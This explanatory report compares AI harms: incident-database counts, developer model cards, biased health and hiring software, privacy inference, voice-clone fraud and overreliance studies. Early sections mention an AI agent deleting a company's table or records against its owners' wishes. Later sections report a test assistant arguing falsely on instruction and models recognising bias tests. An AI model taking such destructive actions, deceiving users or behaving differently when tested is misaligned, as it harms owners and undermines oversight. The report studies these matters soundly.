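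Their four distinctions also apply to "familiar" and "emerging", though they don't cover law, measurement or recognition. They are most useful for unintended goal pursuit, which many people would readily call "long-term". In the case of the deleted table, a current system caused the damage, the effect was immediate, and the loss was a few thousand dollars at most. The harm was therefore near-term in capability, impact and extremity. It was uncertain only in that nobody outside the company could check why the agent deleted the table.

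### Counting recorded cases

Of the six tests, the one based on recorded cases looks the easiest to apply, because anyone can count the cases in an incident database. Members of the public and specialists submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and most of these reports are based on news stories. Editors review the reports and group those about the same event into one incident. In July 2026, the database's page on the MIT taxonomy covered 988 classified incidents.

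| Harm | Classified incidents | Share of the 988 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | 20% |
| Discrimination | 115 | 12% |
| Loss of privacy | at most 76 | at most 8% |
| Overreliance | at most 40 | at most 4% |
| Unintended goal pursuit | at most 8 | under 1% |

The lower three figures are upper limits, because the page lists only the five largest domains and the five largest subdomains. The figure of 76 covers security attacks as well as loss of privacy. The five largest domains add up to 948 incidents, which leaves 40 for human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harm together, of which overreliance is only one part. Of the 261 incidents of AI system safety, failures and limitations, 253 involve a lack of capability or robustness, meaning the system worked badly. That leaves 8 for everything else in the domain, including unintended goal pursuit.

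So far the counts support the executive summary, since its three familiar harms probably have the most recorded cases. But the counts depend heavily on which cases enter the database and who classifies them.

The database's numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), so roughly four in ten incidents were missing from the classified total. Atherton counted 148 additions in the three months to July and, in the May edition, 109 in the previous three months, but those records did not all describe events from the same period. An increase in entries may mean that more harm occurred or that the editors caught up with old cases.

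The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the same reports. It covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, which finds that malicious use, most of it fraud, is the largest category, followed by system safety, failures and limitations. The Initiative also reports that fraud's share of all incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share for lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of the reported incidents. A journalist can easily show readers a fake video, which may help explain why so many of these cases get into the news.

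Two people can also read the same report and classify it differently. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint verdict at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This suggests that the models may classify incidents about as consistently as people do and that severity ratings may be unreliable, but ten incidents are too few to settle either point.

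Classification matters most for unintended goal pursuit. If a news story reports that a company's AI agent wiped its customer records, a reviewer could see a clumsy error and file it under lack of capability, or see a plan that went against the owner's wishes and file it under AI pursuing its own goals. The story may not contain enough detail to decide. Some of the 253 capability failures could therefore belong in the other category, but nobody can tell how many without examining the systems involved.

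The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects cases from the news instead of waiting for submissions. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Using news coverage makes it less dependent on volunteers than the AI Incident Database, but it covers only what established international news outlets choose to publish.

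The OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including privacy, cyberattacks, child safety and synthetic media. Some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some come and go, and others decline. The themes don't match the five harms neatly, because synthetic media, for example, can be used for fraud, political lies or sexual humiliation. A theme's share can fall even as its cases increase, if another theme grows faster.

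All three collections are likely to miss harms that are slow, private or hard to attribute to AI. If a doctor gradually stops checking an AI system's diagnoses, newspapers have nothing to report until a patient is harmed. A company that finds a privacy leak in its chatbot may fix it and tell no one. A job applicant rejected by an AI system may blame bad luck, and a man who loses his savings to a phone scam may never learn that the caller's voice was synthetic. The OECD acknowledges in *AI Incidents* that many incidents never become public and that those in the media are likely to be only a small subset. An earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker listed no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year, which is too low to be a believable measure of AI's effect on jobs and energy use.

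These gaps could reverse the order of the harms. Suppose, for illustration, that newspapers report 1 in 10 cases of AI fraud but only 1 in 1,000 cases of overreliance, and that all 40 possible overreliance incidents are real.

- Fraud: 193 × 10 = 1,930 cases
- Overreliance: 40 × 1,000 = 40,000 cases

The databases can show that a harm happens, which is all the recorded-cases test requires. But nobody knows the true reporting rates, so the databases can't be used to compare how common different harms are. They also don't measure how many people each harm affects. If a reporter exposes a hiring tool that unfairly rejected 2,000 women, the databases may count it as a single incident, the same as a scam with one victim.

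Even a biased record of past cases gives people a starting point for estimating how likely a harm is. Saeri and colleagues note that past cases can partly anchor an estimate for cybercrime, whereas misalignment has no historical base rate. They also note that their experts disagreed more about risks like misalignment. Having records affects how confidently people can rank a harm, whether those records show it to be common or rare.

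### What developers and researchers expect

Researchers can also use recorded cases to check whether the people who build and study AI worry about the harms that actually occur. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues made this comparison in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) using model cards, the pages where developers describe an AI model and its limits. They collected 461,181 cards from a July 2024 snapshot of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

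Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developers had left the website's template unfilled. After the researchers removed copied text, 2,672 cards remained. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the risks from these cards and checked the results by hand, which gave them 2,863 distinct risks. They then compared how often each type of risk appeared in the developers' cards, in 967 risks from an earlier edition of the MIT repository, which they used to represent researchers' concerns, and in 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

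Discrimination and toxic content made up 44 per cent of developers' mentions, and system failures made up 37 per cent. Developers had good reason to worry about these harms, which accounted for 27 and 24 per cent of incidents respectively. Malicious use made up only 4 per cent of developers' mentions, although it accounted for 22 per cent of incidents and 17 per cent of researchers' risks. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15 per cent of incidents.

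Developers thus paid little attention to one of the oldest harms on the list. Rao and colleagues suggest that malicious use depends on human behaviour that is hard to predict. That seems right, since a developer who tests a model will see its errors but won't see how a scammer later uses it. Developers who did mention a relevant risk were sometimes vague. In the card for one video model, they warned that it "outputs realistic faces" but didn't say what harm could result or how to prevent it.

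Overreliance and the loss of human agency together made up 7 per cent of the risks researchers raised, 2 per cent of incidents and 0.6 per cent of developers' mentions. Rao and colleagues regard the researchers as forward-looking, because broad social harms take time to appear and seldom make the news. They may be right, but the figures would look the same if researchers were worrying too much. A harm that seldom appears in a database built from news reports may be rare or may just go unreported.

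Unintended goal pursuit made up less than 1 per cent of both the incidents and the developers' mentions. The model cards predate the wide use of coding agents, so newer cards might give a different result. Developers' concerns had already shifted between 2022 and 2024, when the share of risks about malicious use rose fourfold and the share about privacy and security rose sixfold, both from very low levels.

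The comparison has other weak points. Many developers are also researchers, so the groups overlap. The figures are shares of a total, so a surge in deepfake scams would shrink discrimination's share of incidents even if discrimination stayed just as common. Public model cards also don't show what companies write in their internal records. Still, the gap on malicious use is wide enough to matter in practice. A developer who copies the risk section of a typical model card would warn users about stereotypes and wrong answers but would probably leave out scams.

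## Discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud: what AI changes

Discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud are all older than computers. AI changes how they happen and how many people a single piece of software or a single criminal can reach, but the wrongs themselves remain much the same.

### Discrimination

Software can discriminate even without data on anyone's race or sex. One cause is the choice of what it predicts. Developers often want to predict something that is hard to measure, such as a patient's need for care, so they train the software to predict something easier to measure, such as the patient's medical bills. If bills reflect need less well for one group than for another, even very accurate predictions of bills will be unfair to that group.

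American health systems offer very sick patients extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. This help is expensive, so they use software to choose who gets it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

The software used a year of insurance claims data, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted the patient's total costs for the following year and based a risk score on that prediction. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for extra help and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

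The score was fair as a forecast of costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, and less trust in the health system.

Suppose two patients have the same four illnesses. One sees a specialist for each and costs the insurer $12,000. The other can't get time off work, misses appointments and costs $8,000. Software that predicts both bills perfectly will give the second patient a lower score, though both are equally ill.

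In the hospital's records, Black patients at the 97th percentile of risk scores had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, while White patients at the same percentile had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

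That result would be hard to match with real software, because the simulation used illnesses from the year that the software has to predict. When the researchers trained a new program to predict chronic illness, Black patients made up 26.7 per cent of its highest-risk group, compared with 14.1 per cent for a program trained in the same way to predict costs.

Doctors had the final say over who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients had been picked at random from those with the same scores.

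Changing the target worked much better. The manufacturer checked its own national data on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined health with cost, and kept the same data and training process. This cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Software can spread a bias widely, but its maker can also correct it everywhere at once. A hospital could not achieve a similar reduction in the prejudices of several thousand doctors by changing one line of their instructions.

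Economists have measured hiring discrimination for decades by sending employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the name and counting who gets a call back. Researchers now run the same test on language models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American job postings, one with a distinctively White name and the other with a distinctively Black name. With GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the White-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443.

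- (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names

An earlier experiment with human recruiters at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues point out that a preference in either direction fails the test of equal treatment. Their evidence for a reversal since 2023 is limited because it includes only one model from that year.

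In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) ran a similar test of five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage decisions. They made 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups, and no gap remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. When a model ranked four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 of a place, an effect at least comparable to that of any group's names.

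Vohra and Ravikiran's results also raise a doubt about tests that make the comparison obvious. When the candidates were identical apart from their names, the models nearly always ranked them equal. But when asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, and the models then mentioned a bias test only 2 per cent of the time. In these disguised tests, the researchers could rule out all but a tiny penalty in hiring, but could not rule out small penalties in lending or triage.

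Neither audit would catch the fault in the health software. That software never received a patient's race, so it would have passed a test that swapped one race for another. A name-swap test detects whether a system reacts to the name, but not whether another part of the application, such as a gap in employment, stands in for something else. Comparing the rejection rates of real applicants can reveal that kind of bias, but an employer can answer that the groups had different qualifications.

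Both sides make versions of these arguments in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit before a federal court in San Francisco. Workday sells human resources software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley claims that employers using its screening tools turned him down for over 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. Workday denies discriminating and told HR Dive (2026), a trade publication, that it does not train its recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability. Even if that is true, the tools could still discriminate, as the health software did without using race. In an amended complaint, the applicants alleged that the tools used career interruptions and medical leave, which often accompany conditions such as cancer.

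Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. She kept the claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. This suits a case about software because the applicants don't have to prove what anyone at Workday intended. Lin also accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent". As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, it was plausible that employers had handed Workday part of their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

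Private lawsuits now matter more for this kind of claim. On *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, a lawyer notes that a 2025 executive order turned the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission away from disparate impact cases. The lawyers also report that, according to the applicants' experts, the number of Black applicants rejected differs from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations. No court has yet accepted these statistics.

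That would all but rule out chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap. In an invented example, a tool rejects 80 per cent of White applicants and 81.5 per cent of Black applicants. With 1,000 people in each group, the difference is less than one standard deviation and could easily be luck. With 500,000 in each group, the same difference is about 19 standard deviations. Workday has said that it processed almost a million applications a day in 2024, so even a small gap could amount to a very large number of standard deviations and deprive many people of an interview.

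On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin not to let millions of possible applicants sue as a class, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have already joined the age claim. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Workday argues that each customer sets up the software differently, that employers make their own decisions, and that nobody has shown that the tools assessed most of the applications. Lin plans to hear arguments about the class in March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

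There have been few other lawsuits of this kind. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi*, a French news report on the case, think one reason may be that many applicants don't know employers use AI to screen them. Anti-discrimination law can in principle handle biased software, but it relies on complaints.

### Loss of privacy

An AI system can repeat personal details from its training data, leak what its users typed, or infer private facts from innocuous text. These losses of privacy have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

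A language model is trained by adjusting its internal values until it predicts the next word of its training text well. General patterns of language are enough to predict most text, but not the digits of one woman's phone number, so a model that gets those right has in effect stored them. This is more likely if the same page appears many times in the training data. Someone who types the words that came before the number may then get the number back, as happened with GPT-2. The harm to the woman could range from a few nuisance calls to contact from a violent former partner.

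Researchers measure how much training data a model has memorized by giving it the openings of passages from that data and counting how often it completes them word for word. This count shows how much a determined tester can extract, but not how many people have been harmed.

Phone books and search engines exposed personal details long before language models did. The main change is that these details are now harder to remove. A website can delete a page, but a trained model has no separate entry for each person, so its developer has to block certain answers or retrain it. European data protection law lets people demand that a company erase their data, which is much easier to do with a customer list than with a model. It is better for developers to remove personal details and repeated pages before training.

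Leaks of what users typed usually have more to do with storage than with the model. A chatbot company keeps conversations on its servers, where a bug, a careless employee or a hacker can expose them. In March 2023, for example, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Email providers have had such problems for decades, and the remedies are the same: keeping less data, limiting who can see it, and telling people when it is exposed. Such leaks are also easier to measure, because a company can usually count the accounts involved.

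But people tell chatbots things they would not put in an email, such as details of an illness, a debt and a failing marriage, all in one evening. If the company also trains new models on these conversations, a model released next year could repeat a secret that someone typed this year. This risk made the Samsung workers' slip more worrying than an email sent to the wrong address.

Inference of private information has the weakest precedent, because nobody has to steal or leak anything. Staab and colleagues tested it on Reddit posts. They give the example of someone who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. Melbourne is known for hook turns, an unusual way of turning right at a junction, so a language model can work out that the person probably lives there, even though they never named a city.

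Detectives and stalkers could always do this, but it took them time. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models worked about 100 times more cheaply and 240 times faster than people. If a person needs an hour for each profile, 1,000 profiles would take that person about six months of full-time work and a model just over four hours.

Human readers supplied the correct answers for that test by looking for clues in the same profiles, so the best model's 85 per cent accuracy applies to people who leave clues that a careful reader can find. Accuracy may be lower for people who reveal less. Even at 85 per cent, someone who used the model to guess the incomes of 1,000 people could be wrong about 150 of them, and a lender who relied on those guesses might refuse some of the 150 a loan. The MIT taxonomy's definition of privacy loss covers only correct inferences, so it leaves out people harmed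 by wrong ones.

No good remedy for inference exists yet. Removing names and addresses does little when the clue is a remark about traffic, and Staab and colleagues found that the anonymising tools they tried gave poor protection. Data protection law can cover facts a company infers about someone. But people won't complain about what an insurer has guessed from their old comments unless they find out about it.

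### Fraud

In an impersonation scam, the criminal finds a target, learns enough to sound convincing, makes contact, and persuades the victim to send money. He then has to move the money before a bank can stop it. These steps all predate AI, which mainly makes the middle ones easier because software can look up the target's relatives, write the script and speak in a cloned voice.

Scammers used to choose between sending a million crude emails cheaply, which fooled almost nobody, and spending hours on one person, which was much more likely to work. AI makes the personal approach cheap too. The invented figures below illustrate how much this could matter to a scammer with $2,000 to spend.

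| | Calls by people | Automated calls with cloned voices |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per call | $10 | $0.10 |
| Calls for $2,000 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Share of people who pay | 1% | 0.5% |
| Victims | 2 | 100 |
| Loss per victim | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total loss | $10,000 | $500,000 |

In this example, the automated calls are half as convincing but do 50 times the damage. They also change who is worth calling. With human callers, at $10 a call and one success in 100, the scammer makes a profit only if the average victim loses more than $1,000, so he looks for people with savings. With automated calls, at 10 cents each and one success in 200, the threshold falls to $20, so he can also profit from calling students with almost nothing in the bank.

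Real losses would probably not rise fifty-fold. Criminals need bank accounts to move the money, and these don't become 100 times cheaper when AI voices do. Banks block some payments, and people learn to distrust strange calls, which lowers the response rate for every scammer. The calculation shows why criminals have a reason to use AI, but not how much they have gained from it.

Official loss figures alone can't show how much of the money lost to fraud is due to AI. The Internet Crime Complaint Center, the FBI's office for reports of online crime, put reported losses at $16.6 billion for 2024. That total covers all internet crime, with or without AI, and leaves out unreported losses. To attribute part of it to AI, investigators need evidence from individual cases, such as a recording of a synthetic voice or software on a suspect's computer, and most victims have neither.

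Some frauds clearly involved AI. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI imitations of senior colleagues. But the total lost in proven AI scams does not show how much harm AI has added, because some of those criminals would have stolen by other means. For comparing harms, the useful figure is the loss that would not have happened without AI, which can only be estimated. The full $16.6 billion greatly overstates the cost of AI fraud, while a total of proven cases is almost certainly too low.

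Fraud has the most practical remedies of the three harms, because most of them work whether or not the voice was real. Someone who gets a desperate call from a grandson can hang up and ring his usual number. A company can require two people to approve any large payment. A bank can delay an unusual transfer until somebody has checked it. Since October 2024, British banks have also had to refund most victims tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives the bank that holds a criminal's account a reason to look at it more closely. Prosecution is harder because the caller may be on another continent, but that was already true of telephone scams in the 1990s.

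### When a change of scale makes a harm partly new

In all three cases, AI greatly reduces the human labor involved, whether in reading an application, piecing together a stranger's life from old comments, or making a convincing phone call. Victims also find it hard to trace any of the three harms to AI.

A harm becomes partly new when it gets past a safeguard that worked only because the act was slow, expensive or difficult. Many people's privacy depended less on law than on nobody having time to read everything they had posted. Imitating a familiar voice took talent. Once software can do either for a few cents, people lose that protection even though no law has changed. An increase in cases alone does not make a harm new. If twice as many people fall for the same scam, the police and the banks need more staff, but they know what to do.

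Variety among employers used to protect job applicants, because someone turned down by one prejudiced manager could apply to another company. Suppose that ten employers each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10 million. If they all rely on the same tool, and it always gives her the same score, the chance is 20 per cent. Good applicants receive an average of two wrongful rejections in either case, so statistics on the total would not reveal that the shared tool keeps one good applicant in five out of all ten companies.

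How far this has already happened depends on how similar the tools are in practice. Workday argues, to stop a class action, that every customer sets up the software differently. If so, an applicant rejected by one employer's system still has a reasonable chance with the next. But if the same system screens applicants everywhere, as the applicants claim, they face a kind of discrimination that no single prejudiced employer could have produced.

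## Overreliance on AI systems

Overreliance usually begins when a person chooses to use an AI system, often because it works well, whereas job applicants seldom choose the software that screens them. The user may accept a wrong answer, lose a skill by no longer practising it, or come to depend on a chatbot emotionally. Researchers know much more about why people accept wrong answers than about emotional dependence.

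### Accepting wrong advice

When a system keeps giving correct answers, checking each one starts to feel like a waste of time. The user checks less often or only glances at the answer. Eventually the system gives a wrong answer that looks just like the right ones, and the user acts on it.

Psychologists call this overreliance automation bias, and they first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. Linda Skitka and her colleagues found both in a simulated flight task in 1999. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted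 it. People without the aid monitored the flight better.

Lawyers who cite invented cases are making a commission error. In 2023, two New York lawyers whose client was suing the airline Avianca relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and accepted its answer that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has since collected hundreds of court decisions that deal with invented material. These errors come to light because the opposing side in a lawsuit has a reason to look up every case, whereas hardly anyone else who takes advice from a chatbot has an opponent checking it.

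Experiments show that wrong suggestions can make doctors much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

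The same radiologists saw both right and wrong suggestions, so differences between people can't explain the drop. But the researchers made up the AI product and set its suggestions to be wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, so these figures can't predict how often a real product with a different error rate would mislead radiologists.

Training in AI doesn't seem to remove overreliance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions or ignore them. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the doctors with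 error-free suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

If the errors did damage only in the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points. Random assignment makes it likely that the errors caused this loss. But every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether doctors with a flawed chatbot do worse than doctors without one.

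*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser after a few mistakes. In the first, 123 students answered 30 hard reasoning questions, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each conversation, the students saw the correct answer.

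In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the student's answer. Among students whose assistant had been right every time, 95 per cent switched to its answer, compared with 80 per cent of those whose assistant had been right half the time and 61 per cent of those whose assistant had always been wrong. Jones and colleagues had chosen questions on which the students felt unsure, so they estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance.

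The students became more confident but no more accurate after conversations that lasted just over a minute on average. Their average confidence on the last question rose from 21 to 76 per cent, while the share of correct answers went from 51 to 47 per cent.

When people were not told the correct answers, an assistant's past accuracy made no clear difference to how often they went along with it. Jones and colleagues report that they went along with a consistently wrong assistant 48 per cent of the time and a consistently right one 38 per cent. When people were told the correct answers, they went along with the wrong assistant 21 per cent of the time and the right one 67 per cent. These numbers are lower than those in the first experiment, probably because some later experiments ended with questions that people felt more confident about.

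Feedback is often late or missing in ordinary life. Someone who rewrites a job application on a chatbot's advice and hears nothing back can't tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better.

Jones and colleagues caution that their first experiment shows roughly the upper limit of how much a chatbot can influence people. They had instructed the assistant to persuade, with false information if necessary, whereas most wrong answers from a commercial chatbot are accidental. Students with the consistently wrong assistant noticed that it was often wrong, but rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely.

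Doctors in real clinics may be harder to sway. In the trial behind *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists received material that a chatbot had prepared before the consultation. When the researchers tried to distinguish those doctors' clinical notes from the notes of doctors without the material, they did hardly better than chance. This is weaker evidence than the researchers believe that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the doctors would have on their own. The researchers also did not plant errors to see who would catch them.

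### The overreliance rate

The overreliance rate is the share of a system's wrong outputs that users accept. It is easy to confuse with the amount of harm. In an invented example, a company's staff use an AI system to handle 1,000 cases. The system makes 50 errors and the staff catch 20 per cent of them, so the overreliance rate is 80 per cent and 40 errors get through. The company then buys a better system that makes only 10 errors in the same number of cases. The staff trust it more and catch only 5 per cent, so the overreliance rate rises to 95 per cent, but only 9.5 errors get through on average. Because the system works so well, the company later uses it for ten times as many cases. If the error and overreliance rates stay the same, about 95 errors get through.

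| | First system | Better system | Better system, ten times the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors made | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Share of errors caught | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Errors that get through | 40 | 9.5 | 95 |
| Overreliance rate | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Errors that get through per 1,000 cases | 40 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

If each uncaught error does the same damage, the better system cuts the harm per case by about three-quarters, even though the overreliance rate rises. But total harm more than doubles, from 40 uncaught errors to 95, because the company uses the system on many more cases.

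Whether the wider use is a mistake depends on what happened to the extra 9,000 cases before. They now produce 85.5 errors. If staff used to handle them alone and made 30 errors per 1,000 cases, the company has replaced 270 errors with 85.5. If nobody needed to handle those cases, all 85.5 errors are new.

A real experiment shows how the rate can mislead. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people took advice from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. With one version of the interface they accepted 56.2 per cent of the wrong advice, and with another version 64.6 per cent. The second looks worse, but people using it also accepted more of the correct advice, 77.4 per cent compared with 67.8 per cent. The share of all advice that they treated correctly, by accepting what was right or rejecting what was wrong, was therefore:

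- First version: (0.75 × 67.8) + (0.25 × 43.8) = 61.8 per cent
- Second version: (0.75 × 77.4) + (0.25 × 35.4) = 66.9 per cent

The version with the higher overreliance rate led to better use of the advice overall, at least if accepting a wrong answer does no more harm than rejecting a right one. In medicine, accepting a wrong answer may do far more harm. Richer interfaces only changed how readily people followed advice, whether good or bad, and did not help them tell the two apart.

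*The Decision to Verify* (2026) calls the rejection of correct AI predictions underreliance, and warns that it can do as much harm as overreliance. Underreliance may have occurred in a trial that *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions, where access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A hospital that warns its doctors against AI to reduce automation bias could lower the overreliance rate and still make more wrong diagnoses.

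### Losing a skill through disuse

A person who hands part of a task to a machine gets less practice at it and can lose skill. The loss may not show until the machine breaks down or makes a mistake that the person can no longer spot. Lost skill can therefore also raise the overreliance rate over time.

Overreliance on AI has a precedent in aviation. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have crews fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft from trouble.

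The best recent evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspected polyps on the live video. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced such software. When working without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations beforehand and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

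The study's design can't establish that AI caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. In a comment published by Science Media Centre España (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software was introduced. The heavier workload may have caused doctors to miss more.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they used the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

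| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and found that neither group did clearly better or worse afterwards than before they had it. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same, roughly what one would expect if the software had no lasting effect.

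Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Skill may therefore fade while doctors use AI and return after they stop. If so, a hospital whose software fails for one morning might still have a problem, because its doctors would have had little time to recover their skill.

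The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a modest loss, though. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. For the less experienced doctors as a whole, the data are consistent with odds of finding a polyp anywhere from about a fifth lower to a third higher than before AI. These doctors were also gaining experience over many months, which could have hidden a loss caused by the software. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the software, so perhaps they never relied on it much. A group that never used AI would have helped to separate these effects, but the trial didn't have one.

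Learning with AI may also differ from using it after years of practice. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later did better than doctors who had trained without it. The study used past records from only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

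### Emotional dependence

A chatbot is available at any hour and doesn't lose patience. A lonely person may find it a relief to talk to, return every night, and make less effort to see friends. If the company then changes or withdraws the chatbot, the loss can hurt that person. Talking to a chatbot could instead give a shy person the confidence to talk to people.

Automation bias is only a partial precedent for attachment to AI systems, because it concerns trust in a machine's competence. ELIZA, a simple program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist, is a closer one. He was disturbed by how quickly people confided in it, including his own secretary, who knew it was only a program.

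In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the largest experiment so far, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They measured loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence, which included distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The assigned format and topic made little consistent difference. People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more dependent, and to socialise less.

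That pattern fits the fear that chatbots isolate people, but it is weak evidence that they do. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a type of chatbot but let participants decide how much to use it. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used the chatbot more.

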